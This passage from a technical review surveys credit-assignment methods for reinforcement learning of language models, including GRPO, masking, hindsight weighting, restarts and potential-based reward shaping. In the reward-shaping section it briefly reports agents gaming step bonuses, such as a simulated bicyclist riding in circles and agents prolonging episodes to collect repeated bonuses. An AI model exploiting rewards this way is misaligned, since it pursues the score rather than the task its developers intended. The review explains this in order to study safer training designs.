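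Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that uniform credit follows from GRPO's assumptions. If the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward still to come is the same from every position in the rollout. GRPO subtracts the same group mean at every position, so the advantage is the same everywhere too. In their terms, GRPO provides credit between rollouts but none within them. (Their version omits the division by the standard deviation, which makes no difference here.)

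How credit is spread depends on the baseline as well as the reward. A critic that estimated the chance of success at each position would give different tokens different advantages, even if the only reward came at the end.

### Why does uniform credit work at all?

Uniform credit can't distinguish good steps from bad ones using a single rollout, but training uses many thousands, and a habit unrelated to success appears in right and wrong rollouts alike. Suppose a model produces 1,000 rollouts in groups that each split evenly between right and wrong, so every advantage is +1 or −1. The table shows three invented habits.

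| Habit | Correct rollouts with it (of 500) | Wrong rollouts with it (of 500) | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Let me think" | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Checking the arithmetic | 300 | 200 | +100 |
| Trying a bad substitution | 150 | 250 | −100 |

The bad substitution gets credit in 150 rollouts, including the one described above, and blame in 250 others, so over the whole batch training discourages it. GRPO is therefore indiscriminate within a single rollout, but training as a whole is not. A rat that blamed everything equally could in principle find the true cause this way too, if it fell ill often enough. A model can fail thousands of times without harm, so it can use this slow method.

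Credit for an irrelevant choice would average to zero even if every rollout were correct and had an advantage of +1. Suppose the model starts a sentence with "So" 70% of the time and "Thus" 30% of the time, with no effect on the answer. Each "So" raises the score for "So" by 0.3, and each "Thus" lowers it by 0.7, since making one word more likely makes the other less likely. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Mishra and colleagues use the same fact to show that subtracting a baseline, which is done to reduce noise, leaves the average update unchanged.

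The cancellation has limits. A useless habit that usually accompanies a useful one also receives credit until enough rollouts contain one without the other. A wrong turn from which the model always recovers does not affect the final answer, so its credit averages out to zero too, and outcome reward does not discourage it even if it wastes hundreds of tokens every time.

The larger problem is noise. In the batch of 1,000, chance would typically shift each habit's net credit by about 15 in either direction, which is small compared with the 100 for checking arithmetic. In a batch of 40, checking would get only +4 on average, with chance variation of about 3. Li and colleagues split a token's credit into its own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens. In a long rollout, the second part can be much larger.

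The noise gets worse as rollouts involve more decisions. If the decisions affect the reward independently and about equally, the signal-to-noise ratio for each one varies inversely with the square root of their number. With 100 times as many decisions, the ratio is a tenth as large, and training needs about 100 times as many rollouts to restore it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, observed such noise while training a model to use software tools. At one point in the task a tool was missing, and the right response was to wait. In one group of rollouts the model always waited, but some rollouts earned 1 and others 0 because of what happened later, so the differences in reward contained no information about the decision to wait.

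For this reason Zhang considers one score per rollout workable for reasoning but much weaker for *agents*, models that act over many turns by browsing, running code or calling tools. Their rollouts are often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens long. If a rollout fails because of a wrong tool call on the third turn, dozens of correct actions after it get the same blame as the mistake.

Pretraining also makes the problem easier by limiting what the model tries. A model that chose at random from 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10²⁵ of writing a particular five-token answer. Every rollout would fail, so every advantage would be zero and training would never start. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher, recalls an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents didn't start from a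 language model, and they earned rewards too rarely to learn. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives reinforcement learning a workable starting point, though he is wary of comparing models with animals.

Pretraining helps by narrowing the set of things that could deserve credit, but it does not divide the credit among them. This is more like the generalist kangaroo rat's habit of trying one new food at a time than like a rat's readiness to blame tastes.

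Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain of reasoning matters. Their proof supports this for a single group of rollouts. But over many groups, a step that raises the chance of success will gain credit as long as the model sometimes takes it and sometimes does not. It is still unclear how much faster or better a model would learn if each rollout's credit went to the right steps.

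### Measuring which tokens mattered

The most direct way to test a step is to have the model finish the problem several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If three of ten attempts succeed from before the step and nine of ten from after it, the step raised the chance of success from about 30% to 90%. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, estimates the chance of success at intermediate points this way. This takes a lot of compute because each point requires several new continuations. Other methods use the original rollout to estimate which parts its answer depended on.

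*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) uses masking to assign credit unevenly. The program finds up to ten spans in each rollout, such as a calculation or a sentence, replaces them one at a time with blank filler of the same length, and measures how much less probable the final answer becomes. The spans whose removal lowers this probability most get up to four times the usual credit, and those that lower it least get half.

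The experiments used three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, trained on school arithmetic problems. Masking, which gave the most credit to the most important spans, raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points over uniform credit, although by the end of training only one model's gain was statistically significant. Training also took 32% to 74% longer. When the weights were reversed, so that the least important spans got the most credit, all three models did worse than with uniform credit.

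The spans that mattered most were largely calculations. Chains of equations were 11 times as common among critical spans as among unimportant ones. But masking can miss a necessary step if the rollout repeats its result. In one problem about buffet dishes, working out a sixth of 36 scored about eight times as high as the final subtraction, though the answer needs both. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that the subtraction was mechanical by then. Another likely reason is that the last line repeats the result, so the model can still use it when the subtraction is hidden.

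Hiding 481 of the 13,737 spans (3.5%) instead made the answer more probable. Khandoga and colleagues call these spans *distractors*, and many were headings or restatements of the problem. Distractors were slightly more common in correct rollouts, at about 4.9% of spans, than in incorrect ones, at about 3.2%. The researchers report that 76% of distractors came from incorrect rollouts and take this as a sign that wordy reasoning is associated with failure, but incorrect rollouts contained 83% of all spans.

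The label "distractor" is also misleading for incorrect rollouts. Masking tests the answer that the rollout gave, even if that answer is wrong. A distractor in a failed rollout made a wrong answer less probable, so it may have been the best part of the reasoning.

The method did not help with writing computer programs. Its span finder looks for arithmetic, and a program's correctness depends on many parts working together rather than on one number.

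Li and colleagues also used masking, but on single tokens. They measured how far hiding a token shifted the model's probabilities for the final answer, then gave less credit to tokens with little influence and more to the others, keeping the total the same. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems rose from 51.3% with plain GRPO to 53.7%, but updates took 4.2 times as long per token. A faster approximation, which estimates every token's influence in one calculation, took 1.4 times as long as plain GRPO and reached 53.2%.

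To test whether these scores identified tokens that affected success, they replaced individual tokens in correct rollouts with the model's second choice and let the model finish from there. The scores identified more of the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong than a ranking by the model's uncertainty did.

But the gain depends on the settings. Using the approximation that needs less compute and reducing credit for most tokens gave 89.8% accuracy on school arithmetic, below plain GRPO's 90.5%. Raising credit for some tokens without reducing it for others made training unstable, and accuracy dropped to 81.5%.

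Masking shows what the answer depends on, but it doesn't identify unnecessary steps. To find those, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label which earlier steps each step relied on. Credit then passes backwards from the final answer to the steps it needed, and from those to the steps they needed. A wrong turn that nothing later relied on gets none of this credit. The researchers combine this credit with a measure of whether each step made the correct answer more likely, then blend the result with uniform credit. At the strength they used when testing the method's parts, the 400-token wrong turn in the earlier example would still get +0.7 per token.

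Even so, the effect on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was large. The table shows the share of steps that were dead ends, meaning steps the answer did not depend on, even indirectly. The ranges come from three language models that each labelled the same rollouts.

| Training | Dead-end steps |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 24–29% |
| Plain GRPO | 20–25% |
| GRPO with a penalty for length | 10–14% |
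| GRPO with redundancy-aware credit | 5–6% |

The modest change under plain GRPO fits the idea that harmless wrong turns receive credit and blame that cancel out. GRPO had a clearer effect on the share of tokens spent on dead ends, which fell from 22–26% to 11–17%. The length penalty, applied to the whole rollout, removed about half of the remaining dead-end steps without any information about which steps were useful.

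### Is the placement responsible for the gains?

Uneven credit could improve training even if it doesn't favour the right tokens. To test this, several studies gave tokens random weights or shuffled the measured weights within each rollout. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three models for Khandoga and colleagues. The uniform-credit figure for Zhou and colleagues is calculated from their separate benchmark results.

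| Study | Uniform credit | Measured credit | Random credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandoga and colleagues | 82.4 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 51.3 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 79.0 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

Random credit was no better than uniform credit in any of them. *TIDE* (2026), which describes another reweighting method, also found no gain from random weights or from favouring later tokens. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), shuffling the weights made results worse than plain GRPO on all four measures reported. The accuracy gains therefore seem to come from putting credit in better places.

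Zhou and colleagues' method cut the average answer from about 466 tokens to 352, but shuffling the dependency credit cut it to 340, and assigning credit at random cut it to 343. Uneven weighting was apparently enough to shorten the answers, and correct placement was needed only to keep them accurate.

Assigning credit to the right steps also cannot make up for a score that contains too little information. In one of their tool-use tasks, Chen and colleagues restricted the update to particular turns but kept the single score for the whole rollout. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level of 43.5%, whichever turns they chose. It rose slightly, to 47.3%, only when they also gave the selected turn its own reward.

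### Should sensitive tokens get more credit or less?

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) seems to contradict the masking studies. Its method also gives each token a "counterfactual" score, but takes credit away from the tokens that score highest. The method beat plain GRPO on all five sets of competition problems, by an average of 4.7 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 4 billion.

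Khandoga et al. compute their score by changing part of the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer. He et al. leave the reasoning unchanged but add a message stating either that the solution is correct and brilliant or that it is wrong and terrible, then recalculate how probable each token would have been. A token is *sensitive* if either message changes its probability a lot.

Most tokens hardly changed. Of those that changed noticeably under both praise and criticism, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction both times, so the changes are little help in telling whether a token was right. The most sensitive tokens were words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", which the model could easily have replaced with others. Digits and mathematical symbols were among the least sensitive.

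| | Khandoga and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they change | A span of reasoning | The stated verdict on the solution |
| What they measure | Probability of the final answer | Probability of each token already written |
| What scores high | Calculations | Connecting words |
| What a high score does | Raises credit | Lowers credit |
| Where credit moves | Towards calculations | Towards calculations |

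In practice, both methods shift credit from connecting words to calculations. Zhang warns that researchers create confusion by using the same word, "credit", for a step's causal effect, its plausibility and its value for predicting the outcome.

This explanation resolves only part of the conflict. He and colleagues lower the credit of sensitive tokens by at most 20% before rescaling. They also tried raising it by up to 20%, which still beat plain GRPO, but by less. If a small change in either direction helps, some of the gain may not come from identifying the less useful tokens. Shuffling the weights, as the other studies did, would be a good test of this.

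Connecting words can also matter. "Wait" may mark the point where a model abandons a wrong turn. Training collapsed when He and colleagues lowered the credit of sensitive tokens by 50% or more.

Masking conflicts more seriously, and not just in terminology, with methods that favour tokens the model is uncertain about. *CAST* (2026) describes one such method, for training one model to imitate another. In the single rollout it analyses, digits and operators got only 0.30 times the credit they would have received if it were spread evenly, while content words got 1.53 times as much, which is the opposite of how masking would assign it.

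The answer may depend entirely on one digit, but if the model was almost certain to write that digit, training can change little there. Even with four times the credit, a token with a probability of 99.9% gets a push of only 0.004. The choice that mattered may have come earlier, when the model wrote the words that made this calculation the obvious next step. But a model can also be uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same answer, and credit for that choice is wasted.

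In direct comparisons so far, influence has been a better guide to credit than uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' experiment, weighting by uncertainty raised average accuracy to 52.5%, a gain about half as large as that from masking. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks by replacing tokens in actions that had helped. Later success differed by 13.7 percentage points between replacing high-ranked and low-ranked tokens when the ranking used the method's own credit, but by 4.8 points when it used how unlikely each token was under the model.

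Uncertainty still helps in assigning credit. In *TIDE*, weights based on uncertainty alone gave part of the improvement, as did weights based on a second signal alone, and multiplying the two worked best. A token probably deserves extra credit when the answer depends on it and the model might have written something else. Neither masking nor uncertainty alone can establish both.

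## Which training methods use prior knowledge to place credit?

Masking has to measure, for every rollout, which parts the answer depended on. A training method can instead start with a prior, an expectation about which tokens or actions are likely to deserve credit, much as a rat starts out ready to blame tastes for illness. The evidence is what training learns from the attempts, such as the reward, a comparison between rollouts or the result of retrying a step.

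The simplest designs multiply the two:

credit for a token = advantage of the rollout × weight from the prior

Each token's weight determines how much of the rollout's credit or blame it gets. As with masking, a good test is to assign the same uneven weights to tokens at random.

### How plausible was the token?

Every language model can use its own estimate of what should come next as a prior. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in a method called TACO (tail-aware credit calibration). TACO gives less credit to tokens that were surprisingly improbable in context, since these are more likely to be slips or stray text.

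When a rollout contains such a token but still reaches the right answer, GRPO rewards the token along with the rest. One correct geometry rollout contained a broken formula, some irrelevant Korean and the word "Daisy".

To check whether successful rollouts still contain local errors as training continues, Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark such errors in rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Over the first 50 updates, it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. It is hard to say how common the errors were without the total number of tokens.

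They also ran a simulation in which a program made a series of choices among 100,000 actions, only a few of which earned a point. The program learned better when each choice got credit for its own point than when every choice shared the credit for the total. The gap grew with longer sequences, rarer good actions and smaller groups of rollouts. This supports the case against uniform credit, but the simulation did not test TACO, and it supplied the true reward for every step, which language model training lacks.

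TACO compares a token's probability with the typical probability at that position, calculated as a geometric mean over the tokens the model might have written. The typical probability is high where the model is confident and low where many continuations are reasonable. At the default settings, a token loses credit if its probability is below a threshold of 1% of the typical value:

weight = 0.1 + 0.9 × (token's probability ÷ threshold)

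Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2%. Where the typical probability is 80%, the threshold is 0.8%, and the token keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of its credit. Where the typical probability is 5%, the threshold is 0.05%, so the same token keeps all its credit. TACO makes this reduction only in successful rollouts, so a token below the threshold gets full blame for a failure but only part of the credit for a success. This slightly resembles a rat's suspicion of new tastes.

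On four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, TACO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points over GRPO. It did so by reducing the credit of only about 1.9% of the tokens in successful rollouts. On the smallest model, which averaged 28.6% with plain GRPO, Lou and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing which tokens lose credit.

| What determines the loss of credit | Average accuracy |
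|---|---|
| Probability relative to the typical value (TACO) | 31.7% |
| Probability alone | 29.8% |
| The model's uncertainty alone | 28.5% |
| Random choice | 27.0% |

Taking credit from random tokens was worse than leaving it uniform, so the prior seems to be responsible for the gain. It is less clear whether the prior works by catching errors. Improbable tokens also get the largest updates during training, and shrinking those updates may help simply by making training steadier. Lou and colleagues do not report how many of the errors Claude marked would have lost credit under TACO, and an error the model made confidently would lose none.

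### What kind of event was it?

The nearest parallel to favouring tastes is a rule that favours one kind of action. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tried such a rule on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. Many of an agent's tool calls only look something up. The rule favours calls that change the state of the task, such as sending a payment, on the assumption that these are the ones likely to matter.

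The method compares the text each such call returned with the text at the end of the attempt. It selects the six calls with the most similar text and divides a weight of 1 among them, an average of about 0.17 each. Every other turn gets 0.05. The method then rescales the weights to keep the total credit the same. A token in a selected turn thus gets roughly three times as much credit as a token elsewhere.

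Selvakumar trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with this method for 200 rounds and another with the same credit for every token. At the last step, the first copy succeeded in 22 of 48 rollouts (45.8%) and the second in 17 of 48 (35.4%). With one training run each, the difference could easily be luck. The first copy may also have had easier tasks. It solved half of the easy tasks, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, so its overall rate implies that only about 8% of its tasks were hard, compared with about 17% for the second copy. If the three levels count equally, the success rates are 33.3% and 25.7%.

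The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule about state changes from the effect of the text matching. The rule also makes no difference when a rollout has six or fewer calls that change the state, because every turn then gets the same weight.

Selvakumar's stronger result came from a version that has to discover which events matter. In a small simulated problem, an agent decides whether to repair a watch and finds out 50 steps later whether the repair paid off. The program counts how often each part of the situation changes after each action to find the one part the agent controls. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 1,532 attempts to get 95% of decisions right, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, a 2019 method that trains a network to predict the final reward at every step and credits each step with the change in the prediction. The counting method still has a prior, that only what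 the agent controls can deserve credit, but it learns the rest from evidence.

### What does the action look like in hindsight?

Pretraining gives a language model much broader knowledge of causes than a fixed rule could contain. Several methods apply that knowledge after an attempt has ended, using it as the prior and the record of what each action led to as the evidence.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns such judgements into numbers. One model reads what happened after a given step and writes advice for an agent in the same situation, such as to pick up the green key first. The program adds this advice to the agent's prompt and recalculates the probability of every available action. Leaving aside a scaling factor and a constant for each situation, the estimated advantage is

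advantage of an action = log (probability with the advice ÷ probability without it)

If the advice raises the probability of picking up the key from 20% to 60%, that action gets log 3, or about +1.1. If it lowers the probability of walking on from 50% to 25%, walking on gets about −0.7.

The experimenters tested these estimates in a corridor of ten cells, where an agent must fetch a key from one end and unlock a door at the other. The task is simple enough for them to calculate every action's true advantage. With about ten attempts, the estimates were as accurate as those from averaging the rewards of about 1,000 attempts. This shows that prior knowledge can replace repeated trials, though the task favoured the method because any language model knows that keys unlock doors. Asking the model directly which step was critical worked less well. It identified picking up the key but missed an earlier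 point where the agent often failed to head towards the key.

The experimenters then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. It needed about a tenth as many steps as a model of the same size trained with a critic. When every action in an attempt got the same reward instead, the model did well only on a task it could solve a quarter of the time before training.

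That comparison removed the advice altogether, so it shows that the advice helped, but not that the advice has to come from hindsight. GPT-4o mini wrote the advice, so some of the gain may have come from learning from a stronger model, although the trained model ended up better at the tasks than GPT-4o mini. A second stage of training also used the real rewards directly. In a separate test with hand-written feedback, training still worked when only 70% of the feedback was correct.

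The mathematical argument supports the method less than the corridor experiment does. It proves that any change in the agent's probabilities matches the true advantages for *some* reward. That reward need not be the task's reward, so the theorem holds for bad advice as well as good.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, leave out the written advice. Their program shows the model how the attempt ended and recalculates how probable the action it took would have been. The weight of an action depends on this ratio:

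ratio = score knowing the outcome ÷ score at the time

The score is an average token probability, so that long actions are not at a disadvantage. The program divides each ratio by the average for the attempt, limits extreme values and multiplies the reward by the result. It then compares the weighted reward with those for actions from other attempts in the same observed situation, and adds this comparison to the usual GRPO advantage. If an attempt earns no reward, the weights multiply zero and have no effect, so the prior helps divide credit for success but doesn't help identify which action caused a complete failure.

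An earlier method, GiGPO, compares actions taken in the same situation but doesn't use hindsight, so its results help separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of the comparison. The table gives success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% |
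| GiGPO | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% |

Comparing actions from the same situation accounts for 13 of the 18.5 points that RELACE gained over GRPO on ALFWorld, but only 2.5 of the 8.1 points it gained on WebShop. That comparison relies on evidence rather than prior knowledge. Hindsight may not account for all of the remaining gain, since RELACE also shares credit between neighbouring steps and cancels some of the blame within successful attempts. The figures for GRPO and GiGPO come from an earlier paper.

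An ablation on WebShop supports using a ratio. When the weights used only the hindsight score, success fell to 75.8%, probably because some actions that look plausible in hindsight looked just as plausible beforehand. But the ablation doesn't show that the model was responding to the outcome. He et al. found that praise and criticism usually moved a token's probability in the same direction, so adding almost any text to a prompt may shift the probabilities. Showing the model the ending of a different attempt would be a good control.

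### Can a model name the causes?

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning already contains a prior about causes. Such training usually discounts a reward for every step between the action and the reward, which in effect assumes that recent actions matter more. With a discount of 1% per step, an action 500 steps before the reward gets only about 0.7% of it.

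Explanatory World Models is a method that assigns credit using explanations instead of closeness in time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the record of an attempt, lists the earlier events that contributed to each outcome, and gives each event a weight. The method then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can move the reward again, to the causes of those events, without changing the total.

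In Crafter, for example, a survival game where players gather materials and make tools, one attempt earned 4 points, all given at the end: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The first stage of credit assignment moved the points from the end of the attempt back to those three achievements. The second stage moved some of them to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had earned no points themselves but had made later achievements possible.

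In the main Crafter experiment, which used only the first move, ordinary reinforcement learning stayed close to random play. LaRe, a 2025 method, did better. In LaRe, a language model proposes factors relevant to the reward, and a network learns how they add up to the total. Explanations scored higher than LaRe at every game length, and about twice as high when games could last 1,000 steps.

WordCraft, in which players combine items to create new ones, was a more informative test. Corcoll and colleagues also tested a version that used the true recipes instead of Claude's explanations. On the harder puzzles, Claude's explanations worked almost as well as the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned. Claude may have done unusually well here because WordCraft is based on a published game, Little Alchemy 2, whose recipes could have been in its pretraining data. Corcoll and colleagues did not test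 randomly chosen causes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came simply from giving the reward earlier.

Corcoll and colleagues also tried the method on records of people watching short videos, where causes are much less obvious than in a crafting game. Claude identified videos that might have led a user to return to the service, and the program gave those videos more weight when training a model to predict what users would like. The researchers tried six prompts, each with a different definition of a good explanation. The best prompt improved the model's ability to tell liked videos from skipped ones by about 2 percentage points.

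### What does trying again add?

When a prior directly sets the weights in an update, errors in the prior become errors in credit. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that uses the prior only to decide where to collect more evidence. The model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts. When an attempt fails, the same model rereads it and identifies the first thought that seems wrong. The program keeps everything before that thought and has the model continue from there four times. GRPO compares the four continuations with each other, and the update applies only to the new tokens.

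All four continuations share the same beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what the model wrote afterwards. If the model named a thought that came after the real mistake, the mistake stays in the shared beginning and all four will probably fail. If they do all fail, every advantage is zero, so the bad guess wastes computation but misplaces no credit.

A sick rat cannot collect this kind of evidence, because it cannot return to the same afternoon, skip the saccharin and see whether it still gets sick. It can only taste saccharin again on another day, when other things have changed, and its aversion makes that unlikely.

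Samanta and colleagues tested whether the model's guess about where to restart matters by also restarting from randomly chosen thoughts. They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with about eight rollouts per problem for each method. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO. Restarting at the thought the model had named gave the best result of any method on six of ten benchmarks for the smaller model and seven of ten for the larger one. On programming problems, it reached the same success rate two to three times as fast as GRPO or random restarts.

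The benefit was uneven, however. On olympiad problems like those used in training, the guesses gave no advantage over random restarts with either model. Some of the largest gains were on other subjects and varied a lot between runs. On physics questions, the larger model averaged 45.5% with guesses and 26.9% with GRPO, but the standard deviation across the three runs with guesses was almost 12 points.

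The guesses also weren't especially accurate. On programming problems, only about half fell at or before the first mistake identified by Claude Opus 4.5. When they did, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the guess fell after the mistake. Better guesses could help considerably. Samanta and colleagues prove that if only one position in ten leaves room for improvement, knowing which ones do would cut the number of samples needed for their guarantee by a factor of 100.

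Retrying does not help if the model almost never finds the right step. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied 334 hard mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each. They gave the model one of its failed attempts and a correct reference solution, then asked it to find the first error and write one step to replace it. The model then continued from the new step without seeing the reference solution. The table shows how often it succeeded from different starting points, with 32 tries per problem.

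| Where the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| After the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| A new step, written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| A new step, written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Restarting just before the error worked no better than continuing after it, so finding the error was not enough on these problems. A new step based only on the model's own knowledge roughly doubled the success rate, and using the reference solution raised it another ninefold. Most of the improvement therefore came from evidence about the particular problem. Yang and colleagues discarded new steps that gave away the final answer, but a step can still reveal part of the solution, so the method partly teaches the model something new as well as placing credit.

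Yang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the correct beginning of each failed attempt followed by the new step, and then continued with GRPO. Accuracy rose by nearly 14% on a set of olympiad-level problems and by nearly 10% on average across four benchmarks. This worked better than training on the reference solutions or on complete solutions that the model had rewritten using those references.

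All three approaches used the reference solutions, so the advantage must come from how the method used them. Correcting only the faulty step may have placed credit more accurately. But the corrected attempts were also the closest to what the model would have written anyway, and Yang and colleagues note that training on unfamiliar text can disrupt what a model has already learned.

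## When would a prior help training, and when would it mislead?

A prior can change only how quickly training finds good behaviour, or it can change which behaviour training favours, depending on where it enters the update. In the second case, a wrong prior can mislead the model no matter how many rollouts it gets.

The baseline is a safe place for it. GRPO subtracts the same group mean at every position, but a developer could instead estimate the model's chance of success at each position from the text so far. Mishra and colleagues prove that such an estimate cannot change the average update, even if it is badly wrong. As in the earlier example of "So" and "Thus", extra credit that is the same for every possible next token cancels out on average:

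sum over tokens of [probability × change that makes the token more likely] = 0

The estimate does affect the noise. Suppose a model has solved most of a problem and has a 90% chance of finishing correctly. The last column of the table gives the average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise.

| Estimated chance of success | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (accurate) | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
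| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.73 |

The worst estimate produces about eight times as much noise as the accurate one, but the average update is the same. A good estimate also shifts credit within a rollout. If the chance of success was 50% before a breakthrough and 90% after it, then in a correct rollout the tokens up to and including the breakthrough get +0.5 and later tokens get +0.1. This still doesn't separate the breakthrough from an earlier wrong turn, which also gets +0.5.

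### Can rewards for steps be safe?

A prior can also supply extra rewards along the way, which researchers call *reward shaping*, but this can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

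Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It starts with a *potential*, a number for how promising each situation looks, and rewards each step for the change:

bonus for a step = γ × potential after the step − potential before it

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and at γ = 1 they count as much as earlier ones. The table shows two invented attempts at the same problem, both with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero.

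| Attempt | Potential from start to end | Bonuses | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | +0.4, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0 | −0.1, +0.8, −0.9 | −0.2 |

The intermediate values cancel, so every attempt gets the same total bonus and the best policy doesn't change. The agent on the bicycle would lose as much by riding away as it gained by riding back. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the potential is wrong, as long as it is zero at the end of every attempt. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of step bonus can change the best policy in some task.

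A language model can therefore supply the potential without changing the goal, as in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026). Other systems let a language model write the whole reward function, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that bad judgements there can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes repeated bonuses as a particular risk, because an agent can collect more of them by taking longer.

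In potential-based shaping with γ = 1, the bonuses still to come at any point add up to minus the current potential. If training credits each token with the rewards that follow it, adding the bonuses is the same as subtracting the potential as a baseline. Plain GRPO instead credits every token with the rollout's total reward. The bonuses then add the same constant to every attempt, so they have no effect once the group mean is subtracted.

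Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some older learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. A potential is therefore close to an ordinary prior, a starting belief that evidence can overturn. The ideal potential is the true expected reward from each situation. With that potential, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the learner gains nothing more by looking ahead, so it can judge each action by its immediate result.

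These guarantees concern the best possible policy. They don't promise that training will reach it soon, and a bad potential can delay it considerably.

### What do uneven weights change?

Many methods that use priors multiply each token's credit by a weight. If the weight depends only on the text before the token, it is the same for every possible next token, so it changes how fast the model learns at that point without favouring one choice over another. A weight of zero stops learning there altogether.

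Suppose a model first picks plan A or plan B, then picks method X or method Y for the calculation, each with even odds. The answer is right whenever it picks plan A, and the method makes no difference. A developer who believes only calculations matter gives the plan a weight of 0 and the method a weight of 2. The table shows how each rollout changes the model's scores for A and X, assuming training can adjust the two choices separately.

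| Rollout | Advantage | Push on A, uniform credit | Push on A, with the prior | Push on X, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| A, Y | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| B, X | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| B, Y | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With uniform credit, the model learns to choose plan A. With the prior, its success rate stays at 50% even after a million rollouts, and training only makes its choice of method drift randomly. Larsen and Hyde's rats were in a similar position when a clicker was the only signal of illness. A weight of 0.1 on the plan would have made learning ten times slower but still possible, so a developer unsure of a prior should avoid weights of zero.

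A weight that depends on the chosen token can do more harm, because it can change the direction of learning. In the earlier example, the model wrote "So" 70% of the time and "Thus" 30% of the time. The choice made no difference and every rollout had the same advantage of +1, so the pushes cancelled out. If a prior halves the credit for "So", the average push on "So" becomes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.105, and training moves the model towards "Thus" even though it is no better. An accurate baseline would prevent this, because the average advantage at that point would be zero.

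Some methods introduce such a bias deliberately. In the earlier example of Lou and colleagues' method, an improbable token kept 32.5% of its credit after a success and all of its blame after a failure. If half of the rollouts containing it succeed, its average credit is 0.5 × 0.325 − 0.5 = −0.34, so training would discourage the token even though it did no harm. That helps if most improbable tokens are mistakes, but it also discourages a rare good idea until its success rate is high enough to make up for the lost credit.

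In *TACO* (unrelated to Lou and colleagues' method of the same name), Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents that answer questions about images by running code, for example to crop a picture. If a tool call made no difference to the final answer, their method withholds credit for the answer from that call. They prove that withholding credit never turns it into blame for any token in any rollout. However, the average over rollouts can still change direction. Halving the credit for "So" never turned it into blame either.

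### How does training differ from food poisoning?

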